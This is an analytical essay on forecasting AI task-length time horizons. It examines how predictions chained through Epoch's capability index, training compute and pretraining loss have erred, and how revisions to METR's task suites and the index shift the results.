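Epoch's predictions put the three models in the wrong order. Epoch predicted that Gemini 3 Pro would have the longest time horizon, but it turned out to have the shortest. Mordi described the predicted order as matching the observed data, but METR had not yet published a time horizon for at least two of the three models.

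A forecaster could have made more accurate predictions than Epoch's in December without using an index. Doubling METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 every four months, the pace METR had already reported, gives 4.1 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 for GPT-5.2. These predictions have a typical error of 0.24 doublings, compared with 0.72 for Epoch's.

The capability scores seem to have caused much of the gap. At five points per doubling, the predictions imply that Gemini 3 Pro then scored about 2.4 ECI points above GPT-5.2, which had been out for only three days, and 4.6 above Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* later listed GPT-5.2 at 155, Gemini 3 Pro at 153 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 152. Keeping the prediction for Gemini 3 Pro at 4.9 hours and using these later differences would give 6.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, reducing the typical error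 for the three models to about 0.26 doublings.

A score can also change long after a model's release. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 3 Pro was 154.0 in one version of its data and 153.1 in another. The interval in the second version, from 151.3 to 155.1, is wider than the 2.4-point gap that the predictions imply between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

METR had also enlarged its task suite in January 2026, after Epoch made the predictions. The change raised GPT-5's time horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 23 minutes, so a line fitted to the older figures would tend to underestimate later time horizons. The change cannot explain the miss for Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite and 4 hours 53 minutes on the new one.

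### How another model's scores changed the February predictions

The February forecaster built a modified version of the ECI from ten benchmarks that were difficult or tested agents, four of which were not in Epoch's index at the time. The second link was a straight line from the modified index to the logarithm of the time horizon, fitted to eight models from 2025, with up to twice as much weight on the most capable ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 lay almost exactly on the line, but both had been used to fit it.

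Of the two new models, GPT-5.3-Codex had only three published scores and Claude Opus 4.6 only four. The one benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% on it and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63%. Claude Opus 4.6 also had a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark in the set, which put its predicted time horizon far above that of GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster suspected that the developers had published their most flattering results, and so settled on personal estimates of 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

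Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks. Nobody had retested the other two models, but their estimated capabilities changed because item response theory estimates the capabilities of all models and the difficulties of all benchmarks together. The new scores lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering problems.

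If a benchmark's estimated difficulty falls by five points, a score of 50% on it indicates a capability five points lower than before and a time horizon about half as long. Claude Opus 4.6 had a score on ARC-AGI-2 but not on SWE-Bench Pro, while GPT-5.3-Codex had a score on SWE-Bench Pro but not on ARC-AGI-2. After the refit, GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly ahead.

METR published its measurements on 20 February, the day the forecaster added the refit. It put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, later corrected to 12, about twice the figure for GPT-5.3-Codex. The original fit therefore ranked the two models correctly, and the refit reversed the order despite using more data. This is only weak evidence against refitting, because METR's intervals for the two models overlap widely. Barry's preferred curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 8.4 hours, which would make the forecaster's 8.7 hours nearly exact.

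Before the measurements, the forecaster also asked Twitter followers for their guesses, which averaged 7.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. The typical error was 0.59 doublings, compared with 0.48 for the forecaster's own estimates. With only two models, that difference could easily be luck.

### Anthropic's change from 25 evaluations to 11

The consultant's first line, which predicted time horizon from Anthropic's internal index, had the highest R² of all these fits, above 0.99, but its predictions changed within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated the model's score from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 used for earlier launches. All the scores on Anthropic's chart moved slightly, and the consultant inferred that Anthropic had recalculated them on the smaller set. The consultant then read the scores off the chart again and refitted the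 line.

The 50% time horizon fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 16% for Mythos Preview, whose 80% time horizon fell from 5.5 hours to 4.6. These are changes of 0.25 to 0.3 doublings. No one could have foreseen them from the R², because the consultant calculated it within a single version of the index.

An earlier mistake by Anthropic could have caused a larger error. Epoch sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, but Anthropic's first chart set the October 2024 version to 130. The two versions are 0.16 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, or 0.85 doublings under their formula. The consultant's published predictions avoided the problem because Anthropic had fixed the scale by then. A forecaster who combined a score from the first chart with a line from the second would have carried the mismatch into the prediction.

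### Two versions of Mythos Preview

METR published time horizons for Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026. The 50% time horizon was above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable, so it is compatible with Donahue's prediction of 16 hours and with both of the consultant's predictions. The 80% time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, which the suite could measure. That is 0.8 doublings below the consultant's first prediction, 0.6 below the revised one, and 0.2 above Donahue's prediction of 2.7 hours.

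METR had tested an early version of the model from February or March, while the predictions used scores for the version launched in April. The consultant cites an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute that found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests, and considers a similar gap in software engineering plausible. The early version's result is therefore not a fair test of either forecaster. If the launch version was better, the consultant's prediction was closer than it looks and Donahue's was further off.

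Ordinary progress would probably not close the whole gap. At one doubling every four months, 0.8 doublings take more than three months and 0.6 take more than two, but the two versions were at most about two months apart. The last stage of training could have added more than the usual trend, or the prediction could still have been too high. METR's June test of Claude Mythos 5 did not show which explanation was right, because METR again compared against an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

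The limits of the suite also affect which predictions can be checked. If a model's time horizon is much longer than predicted, it is likely to exceed the measurable range, so the prediction goes unchecked instead of counting as a large miss. The five checked predictions therefore cover a range in which large underestimates could still be measured, and they provide little evidence about errors at 30 or 40 hours.

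The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November make it possible to measure longer time horizons. But the consultant fitted the line to results from the old suite, so a mismatch between a new measurement and an old prediction could come from the change of suite or from an error in the line.

### Why a high R² says little about the next model

Donahue's fits show that curves with similar R² can give very different predictions. Donahue fitted six curve shapes to 19 models and used them to predict the 50% time horizon of Mythos Preview. A straight line (R² = 0.946) gave 15.9 hours, a quadratic (R² = 0.959) gave 27.1 hours, and a cubic, which had the highest R² (0.978), gave 7.7 hours. The curves nearly coincide within the range of the data but separate beyond it, and Mythos Preview was almost ten points above the most capable model in the fit.

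Donahue preferred a straight line through the 14 most recent models, which had an R² of 0.977 and predicted a time horizon of 16.4 hours. The consultant's line, with an R² above 0.99, predicted 40.3 hours for the same model. The two predictions differ by 1.3 doublings, more than any of the five errors in the table. The forecasters used different indices. Donahue's relied on scores published by developers, while Anthropic's relied mostly on internal benchmarks. Anthropic also cautioned that few benchmarks were hard enough to determine the model's score precisely, so both inputs were uncertain.

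A high R² is easy to get with few data points. Ho and colleagues found an R² of 0.97 when they predicted time horizon from FrontierMath scores alone, but they put little weight on it because only about ten models had both measurements. Donahue got 0.968 from a single web-browsing benchmark with four models. When Donahue left out each model in turn and predicted its time horizon from the others, the median error was 28%, compared with 9% for the 14-model line, which had nearly the same R².

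The models in these fits also improved steadily over time, and any two quantities that rise together will be strongly correlated. Among the eight models in Donahue's data released between September 2024 and August 2025, the index accounts for 97% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but the release date alone accounts for 90%. Most of the index's high R² therefore reflects only that newer models are better, and a forecaster needs to know how much the index adds to the date.

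Donahue's data allow a rough test. The table shows what lines fitted to those eight models predict for the six models released from November 2025 to February 2026.

| Model | Predicted from the index | Predicted from the release date | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.0 hours | 5.3 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 hours | 5.3 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 5.5 hours | 4.9 hours |
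| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 hours | 6.1 hours | 5.9 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 hours | 8.7 hours | 12.0 hours |

Predictions from the index have a typical error of 0.29 doublings, compared with 0.43 for predictions from the release date, so the index adds information. Part of its advantage is that it can separate models released on the same day. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 both came out on 5 February, and only the index predicts a longer time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, although the predicted gap is much smaller than the one METR measured.

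This test is easier than the one the forecasters faced. Donahue calculated the index in April 2026, when more scores were available for the new models and for the benchmarks they had taken, and all the time horizons come from the same corrected suite. The forecasts published at the time for five of these six models had a typical error of 0.63 doublings, compared with 0.31 for the hindsight line on the same five models.

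## Forecasts that run from computing power to task length

Forecasters can estimate an existing model's time horizon from its benchmark scores. Future models have no scores yet, so long-range forecasts often start from compute, which companies plan years in advance. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used this approach in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth before 2030 would delay AI's ability to do long tasks.

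### The model

Whitfill and colleagues distinguish training compute, C, from experimental compute, E, which researchers spend on trial runs to find better methods. A third quantity, A, measures how good the methods are. If A doubles, a training run is worth twice as much, so A × C is the effective compute. Their model has two equations for the time horizon Y:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

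The first equation makes time horizon a function F of effective compute alone. The second comes from the economics of ideas and makes A grow faster when there are more experiments, with λ setting how much faster. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ / A^β, so better methods take more experiments to keep improving at the same rate. The growth rate of A is constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that A gets close to this steady rate within months.

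Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as their total, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and OpenAI's total research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The forecast itself needs no values for γ, λ or β, only a ratio of past growth rates:

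future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

For OpenAI this ratio is close to 1 because the two series grew at nearly the same rate, a factor of 3.3 a year at METR's seven-month doubling time.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family are trained by nearly the same methods and differ only in the amount of compute. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. They fitted one slope to 30 points, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation that the constants left unexplained.

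The points flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced the compute figures with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss (a model's error in predicting text), much as Pimpale and colleagues had done. This raised the R² to 0.949. The fitted γ is about 0.454, so ten times more compute with unchanged methods makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

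Most of these points depend on a further link, a conversion from benchmark scores to time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues used it to impute the time horizons for the Qwen models, while those for the Llama models came from METR's tasks, in a less careful run than usual. Llama 3.1 comes in three sizes, so about 27 of the 30 points must have been imputed, and a single Qwen model supplies a separate point for each benchmark. If the conversion made every time horizon on a benchmark too long by the same factor, only the constants would change. An error that grew with the score would tilt or bend the line, and the test could not distinguish it from a real change in γ. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, since it covers only two model families and the line still bends slightly.

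The test also varies compute while methods stay the same, so it provides no evidence for the other half of the theory, that experimental compute determines how fast methods improve. With γ at 0.454 and a seven-month doubling time, effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3.5 to better methods, with a 95% interval from 2 to 37, which leaves about 3.9 for training compute. If methods kept improving 3.5-fold a year whatever happened to compute, halving the growth rate of training compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about a quarter instead of a half.

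A related problem is that A may depend on C. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10% of compute in small training runs and makes large ones four times as efficient. If many methods are like this, the slope within a family combines the effects of more compute and of methods that work better at scale. Davidson thinks this hardly distorts AI companies' own measurements of algorithmic progress, because the companies probably repeat those measurements every few months. But the Qwen and Llama families span about four orders of magnitude in compute.

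### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, it reaches one month seven years later than on the trend. The delay is longer because the 80% time horizon starts further from one month, so more of its growth falls in the slow years.

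A curve in which γ declines as compute grows had an R² of 0.972, barely above the straight line's 0.949, but it delayed the one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two. It is hard to tell from the Llama and Qwen data which of the two fits is correct.

### Two steady trends always fit each other

If the logarithm of the time horizon grows by a constant g a year and the logarithm of compute by a constant h a year, plotting the first against the second gives a straight line with slope g/h. The historical fit would therefore look just as good if the two had risen for unrelated reasons.

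OpenAI's staff, for example, has grown about 1.6-fold a year, according to an estimate that Whitfill and colleagues cite. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon has therefore grown 2.5 times as fast as the staff. By the same formula, halving the growth rate of the staff would halve that of the time horizon, and a forecaster could use projected staff numbers in place of projected compute. The theory and the test on model families are the only reasons to prefer compute to staff numbers, or to calendar time, as the basis for the forecast.

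A change in the pace of one trend can test whether the ratio between the two growth rates is fixed. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. If the ratio were fixed, growth in compute would also have sped up by 40%, but Whitfill and colleagues treat compute growth as constant through 2025. The more likely cause of the speedup is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning (practice on problems with automatic scoring).

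The model could treat this as a one-time jump in A, after which the old ratio returns. Some evidence supports this. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist splits the record ECI by company and finds that the 2024 speed-up occurred only at OpenAI. The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled about a year later, which nostalgebraist suspects was the same reinforcement-learning effect arriving late. If so, a ratio fitted only to OpenAI's models includes a speed-up that Anthropic had not yet had. But a one-time jump can last for years, and a forecast that ignores it will be too low while it lasts.

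### Errors in the compute series

OpenAI doesn't publish how much compute it uses. Whitfill and colleagues estimated its spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into FLOP. They say the conversion requires guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how heavily it used them. Epoch AI calls its figures, which come from press reports of OpenAI's spending projections, "quite uncertain". For 2024, the reports gave $3 billion for training models and another $1 billion for "research compute amortization", but it is unclear exactly what each covers.

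Counting $3 billion instead of $4 billion shifts one year's compute by 0.4 doublings, which has little effect on the growth rate because the series rose by about 12 doublings between 2018 and 2025. Errors that grow or shrink over the period matter more. If chips were half as busy at the start as at the end and the estimates ignored this, the true growth would be about 13 doublings, and the estimated ratio of horizon growth to compute growth would be about 8% too high.

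The model also depends on training and experimental compute growing together, which doesn't always happen. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more for each new generation. Whitfill and colleagues give a correction term for this case. With their figures (training takes a tenth of the total, and λ/β is 0.95), a year in which training compute stalled while experimental compute grew 3.3-fold would produce about half the horizon growth that the simple formula predicts. But time horizons were growing faster than before when GPT-5 came out.

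### AI as a research worker

In the main model, only compute improves the methods. Whitfill and colleagues state that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research and progress accelerates without more chips. They add that their model is accurate only until one begins.

An appendix adds human researchers to the equation, with about two thirds of the weight. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, if staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. The result changes if AI systems count as researchers. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, the same equation implies that research labour growing about 5.5-fold a year would cancel the effect of halving compute growth. Copies of an AI system could multiply that fast, but the equation assumes they can substitute for human researchers and that a shortage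 of experiments doesn't become a harder limit.

### How an error in the ratio becomes years

The table uses a simplified version of the forecast to show how the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth affects when the time horizon reaches a month of work, about 167 hours. The calculation starts from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, which is 6.2 doublings short of a month. It assumes that compute grows 3.3-fold a year until the start of 2028 and about 1.3-fold a year after that, a pace chosen to reproduce the published date of 2033.

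| Ratio | Compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year | Compute slows in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | mid-2029 | late 2034 |
| 1.0 | early 2029 | early 2033 |
| 1.1 | late 2028 | late 2031 |
| 1.4 | early 2028 | late 2028 |
| 1.75 | late summer 2027 | late summer 2027 |

An error of 10% in either direction gives a range of dates less than a year wide if compute keeps growing, and about three years wide if it slows. In the slowdown case, the time horizon gains only 0.4 doublings a year after 2028, so each missing doubling delays the date by two and a half years instead of seven months. The 8% error from idle chips would then move the date by more than a year.

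The lower rows are more important. A ratio of 1.4 corresponds to the 40% speed-up that Epoch AI estimated, and 1.75 corresponds to a doubling every four months with no change in compute growth. In both cases, most or all of the increase in task length happens before compute growth slows, so the slowdown has little effect on the forecast date. The forecast of 2033 therefore depends less on OpenAI's spending plans than on whether the faster growth since 2024 continues.

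The time horizon has so far kept growing faster than a ratio of 1 implies. With that ratio, it would have been about 10 hours in November 2026, or 15 hours if the forecast starts from GPT-5's figure on METR's enlarged suite. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours. METR changed the suite again in between, but that change would have to have more than doubled the measured horizon to explain the gap.

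### Ten times more compute, five times longer tasks

A simpler approach is to plot time horizons against training compute, without the theory. The LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combines METR's 50% time horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates. On log-log axes, the fitted line has a slope of 0.694, so ten times more compute is associated with a time horizon about 5 times longer (10^0.694). The R² was 0.73, and release date predicted the time horizon better than compute did.

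The author points out that this slope combines the effects of more compute and better methods. Qwen2 72B, for example, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer time horizon. A fit to only four GPT models was much closer, and in it ten times more compute went with a time horizon 3.2 times longer.

These figures differ from Whitfill and colleagues' largely because the estimates hold different things fixed. With methods unchanged, ten times more compute multiplies task length by 2.8. Across the models METR has measured, which come from different companies and years, the factor is about 5. Over OpenAI's history, when ten times more research compute arrived together with years of better methods, it is about 10. A chained forecast that takes its compute path from one setting and its slope from another will be wrong even if both fits are excellent. Noise in the compute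 estimates may also have lowered the figure of 5 through regression dilution.

The slope has a large effect on long extrapolations. The post puts the practical limit for a single training run at around 10^31 FLOP, enough for tasks of about 2.5 months, and calculates that 100-year tasks would need about 10^35 FLOP. With the GPT-only slope of 0.509 and the same starting point, they would need about 25 times more compute than that.

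Commenters also objected that two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lie above a line drawn through the older GPT models, and that a single compute total does not show how much went into reinforcement learning. One commenter attributed the weak correlation partly to the choice of frontier models, and expected compute to predict task length better among models of many sizes.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to task length

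Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is an intermediate measure that responds directly to compute. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how it is calculated. For each word or word fragment (token) in a text, the calculation takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, then averages the results. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

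The relationship between compute and loss is among the best studied in the field. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) reviews the evidence that loss falls as a power law in compute, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's own record of pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards across companies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the 13 published models, which OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

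The faster fall in loss does not imply a seven-fold speed-up in capability. In the earlier years, the time horizon doubled every seven months, or 1.7 times a year, while the loss fell by 0.022 a year. A line fitted to those years would give 78 doublings for each unit of loss. At the new pace of loss reduction, that slope predicts 12 doublings a year, a factor of more than 4,000. The actual gain was about 2.8 doublings, from GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours in December 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours in November 2026.

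The slope is so steep because improvements other than lower loss were also lengthening the time horizon. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but ECI capability scores of 127 and 149. At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, a forecast chained through loss would give the two models roughly the same time horizon, when their scores imply horizons that differ by a factor of about 20.

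A step from loss to task length therefore assumes that reinforcement learning adds the same amount to every model with a given loss, or at least an amount the forecaster can predict. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. METR researchers hypothesize that another variable is missing, namely how well a model uses additional output. Differences in this could explain why the loss broke from its trend and the ECI did not (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

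The step also assumes that a unit of loss means the same thing throughout the record. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 0.045 with no change in the model. That rise would equal two years of progress at the old rate and make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact. The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI says the test sample is small. Larsen, Lifland and Westover add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a company could change the loss by training for a slightly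 different objective, without making the model less capable.

Even if the break is real, it may not last. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then fixed the problem, so two years of research and unused compute took effect within months. If so, the loss should soon return to a slower decline. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help settle the question by showing whether the newer models used more compute or got more out of each unit of it.

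According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new pace and more than three years at the old one. We can't tell from either date how long a task such a model could complete, because no one has fitted the link between loss and task length across the change in how OpenAI trains its models.

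## Measures that change under the same name

A fitted link connects two measures, and the organisations that publish them keep revising how they calculate them without changing the names. Some revisions shift the level, so every model gains or loses about the same number of ECI points or doublings. Others change the slope, so models at one end of the scale move more than those at the other. If each ECI point adds 0.2 doublings, a level shift of 5 points makes every derived time horizon wrong by a factor of two, whether the forecast is for next month or three years ahead. A 10% stretch of the scale around GPT-5 leaves a model at GPT-5's level unchanged but adds 2 points, or 0.4 doublings, to a model 20 points higher.

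### Three task suites for the time horizon

METR calls its original suite, from March 2025, Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0) and used it for models up to November 2025. TH1.1 followed in January 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and raised the number of tasks that should take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update introduced the third suite, here called TH2.

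| Suite | Published | Doubling time | Models covered | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | March 2025 | about 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.3-fold |
| TH1.1 | January 2026 | 4.3 months | after 2023 | 6.9-fold |
| TH2 | November 2026 | about 3.6 months | recent frontier models | 10-fold |

About half of the apparent speed-up from a 7-month doubling time to a 4.3-month one comes from dropping the slower early years, and the other half from changing the tasks. METR put the 4.3-month figure about 20% below the old suite's figure for the same years, which implies that the old suite, TH1.0, gave about 5.4 months for models after 2023. Doubling times of 7, 5.4 and 4.3 months correspond to 1.7, 2.2 and 2.8 doublings a year.

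The 3.6-month doubling time published with TH2 may not mean that progress sped up again. By counting only from 2024, *METR time horizons now 10x year* had already found roughly tenfold annual growth on TH1.1, which is a doubling about every 3.6 months. Press reports by Newsroom America and Faisal give four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart, but the paper that introduced the chart put it at seven.

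The move to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's time horizon by 48%, or 0.57 doublings, but Claude Opus 4.5's by only about 1%. No single factor therefore converts old figures to the new suite, and a link fitted to a mixture of old and new figures has a slope that matches neither suite's trend. Redefining the human times is less of a problem, because in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis it mainly shifted levels rather than the slope.

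Conversion to TH2 is hardest for the strongest models. TH1.1 gave Claude Mythos Preview only a lower bound of 16 hours, so there is no old point estimate to compare with a new one. The human times may also be less reliable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Expert estimates are cheaper but noisier, and a bias that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend.

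### How the ECI has changed since its launch

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described an index built from nearly 40 benchmarks. By mid-2026, Epoch AI counted 41 benchmarks in it. The net change is small, but a new benchmark mostly affects the scores of models tested on it, which are usually recent. Additions therefore tend to change the index's slope over time more than its level.

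A new benchmark can also change what the index measures. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fits the kind of data the ECI uses with four scales instead of one. The resulting scales are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. If Epoch adds several agentic benchmarks, a single index will track agentic capabilities more closely, and models that are good agents will rise on it.

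The two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, hide part of any change and pass it on to other models. Epoch estimates capabilities on a raw scale and then converts them with

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Suppose new results widen the raw gap between the two anchors by 10%. The anchors stay at 130 and 150, but a model that scored 170 falls to 166.4, although nobody has learned anything new about it. A growth rate of 15 points a year falls to 13.6.

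In early 2026 Epoch also stopped scoring each setting of a model separately, such as medium and high reasoning effort. Each model now gets its strongest result across all settings, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* had listed GPT-5 mini at medium effort at 142.0, while a table that Epoch AI compiled from data of 1 September 2026 lists GPT-5 mini at 145.9. OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort and Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking once shared a score of 138.6, but in the September table they are at 141.5 and 144.4. Later refits account for some of these differences, but scores would be expected to rise under the new rule. The rule raises the scores of models with several settings, most of them reasoning models, but not of a 2023 model with only one, so it changes the slope of the trend as well as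 its level.

The largest change came in November 2026, when Emilia Álvarez and Barry replaced the statistical model with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for every quantity. An AI model's ECI is now the average of its range. The new statistical model treats each benchmark score as a draw from a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces a score of 100% with 99.9% before fitting.

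Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on the value Epoch substitutes for a perfect score. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and noise of 0.1, the centre of Epoch's starting assumption, Epoch's formula puts the capability that best explains a perfect score about 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty if the substitute is 99.9%, and about 17 points above it if the substitute is 99%. The four-point difference equals 0.8 doublings. The effect on a real model is smaller, because Epoch admits only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, and those scores constrain the estimate.

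The ECI scores of old models have fallen a lot. Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese open-weight model from 2023, scored 102.6 in the September table but 92 on Epoch AI's later page *Baichuan2-13B*. The same page lists Mistral 7B at 103, down from 111.8, and Qwen-7B at 90, down from 106.3. The most likely cause is the switch to the Bayesian model. The gaps between these three models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew by roughly 40% to 70%. This hardly affects a trend fitted to recent frontier models, but it often affects a fit from compute to the ECI, because developers publish compute figures mainly for small open models. The slope of such a fit would now be much steeper.

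### Two accounts of one acceleration

Epoch AI's published growth rates for the ECI before and after its speed-up around 2024 have changed over time. In December 2025, Epoch reported growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. In September 2026, it reported 6 and 14.

The earlier rate differs mainly because the two fits start at different points. For the December account, Epoch extended the index back to December 2021, so the slope includes the steep climb to GPT-4. The September fit starts with GPT-4 itself, in March 2023. The record among non-reasoning models rose from 126.2 then to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or 5.8 points a year. Epoch had warned that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the rate of 8 points a year depends on the least certain data.

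The later rate differs partly because the two accounts treat a jump differently. The September account fits one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, and the lines are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Neither slope includes that jump. The December account joins all record-setting models into one series, so the jump counts as growth and makes the slope steeper.

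For a forecast that continues the recent trend, 14 and 15 points a year are nearly the same. The choice matters more to a forecaster who expects growth to fall back to its old rate, because at 0.2 doublings a point, 8 and 6 points a year lead to time horizons that differ by a factor of 1.7 after two years.

Version changes also make it harder to judge whether a forecast failed. The September line gives about 168 for the second week of November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 a week after Epoch changed its statistical model. That score is at the top of the interval, but the interval comes from the old version of the index and the score from the new one, so some of the 6-point gap may come from the revision rather than from progress. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities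 Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores if Epoch revises its method, but if the scores' meaning changes, the person who settles the question may adjust them or declare the outcome ambiguous.

### What training compute leaves out

Until about 2024, pretraining used nearly all of a language model's training compute, so one FLOP figure described its whole training reasonably well. Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by adding reinforcement learning to the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-V3. In the September ECI table, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. A link from pretraining FLOP to the ECI would predict the same score for both and miss the 6.6-point difference, which corresponds to 1.3 doublings of time horizon.

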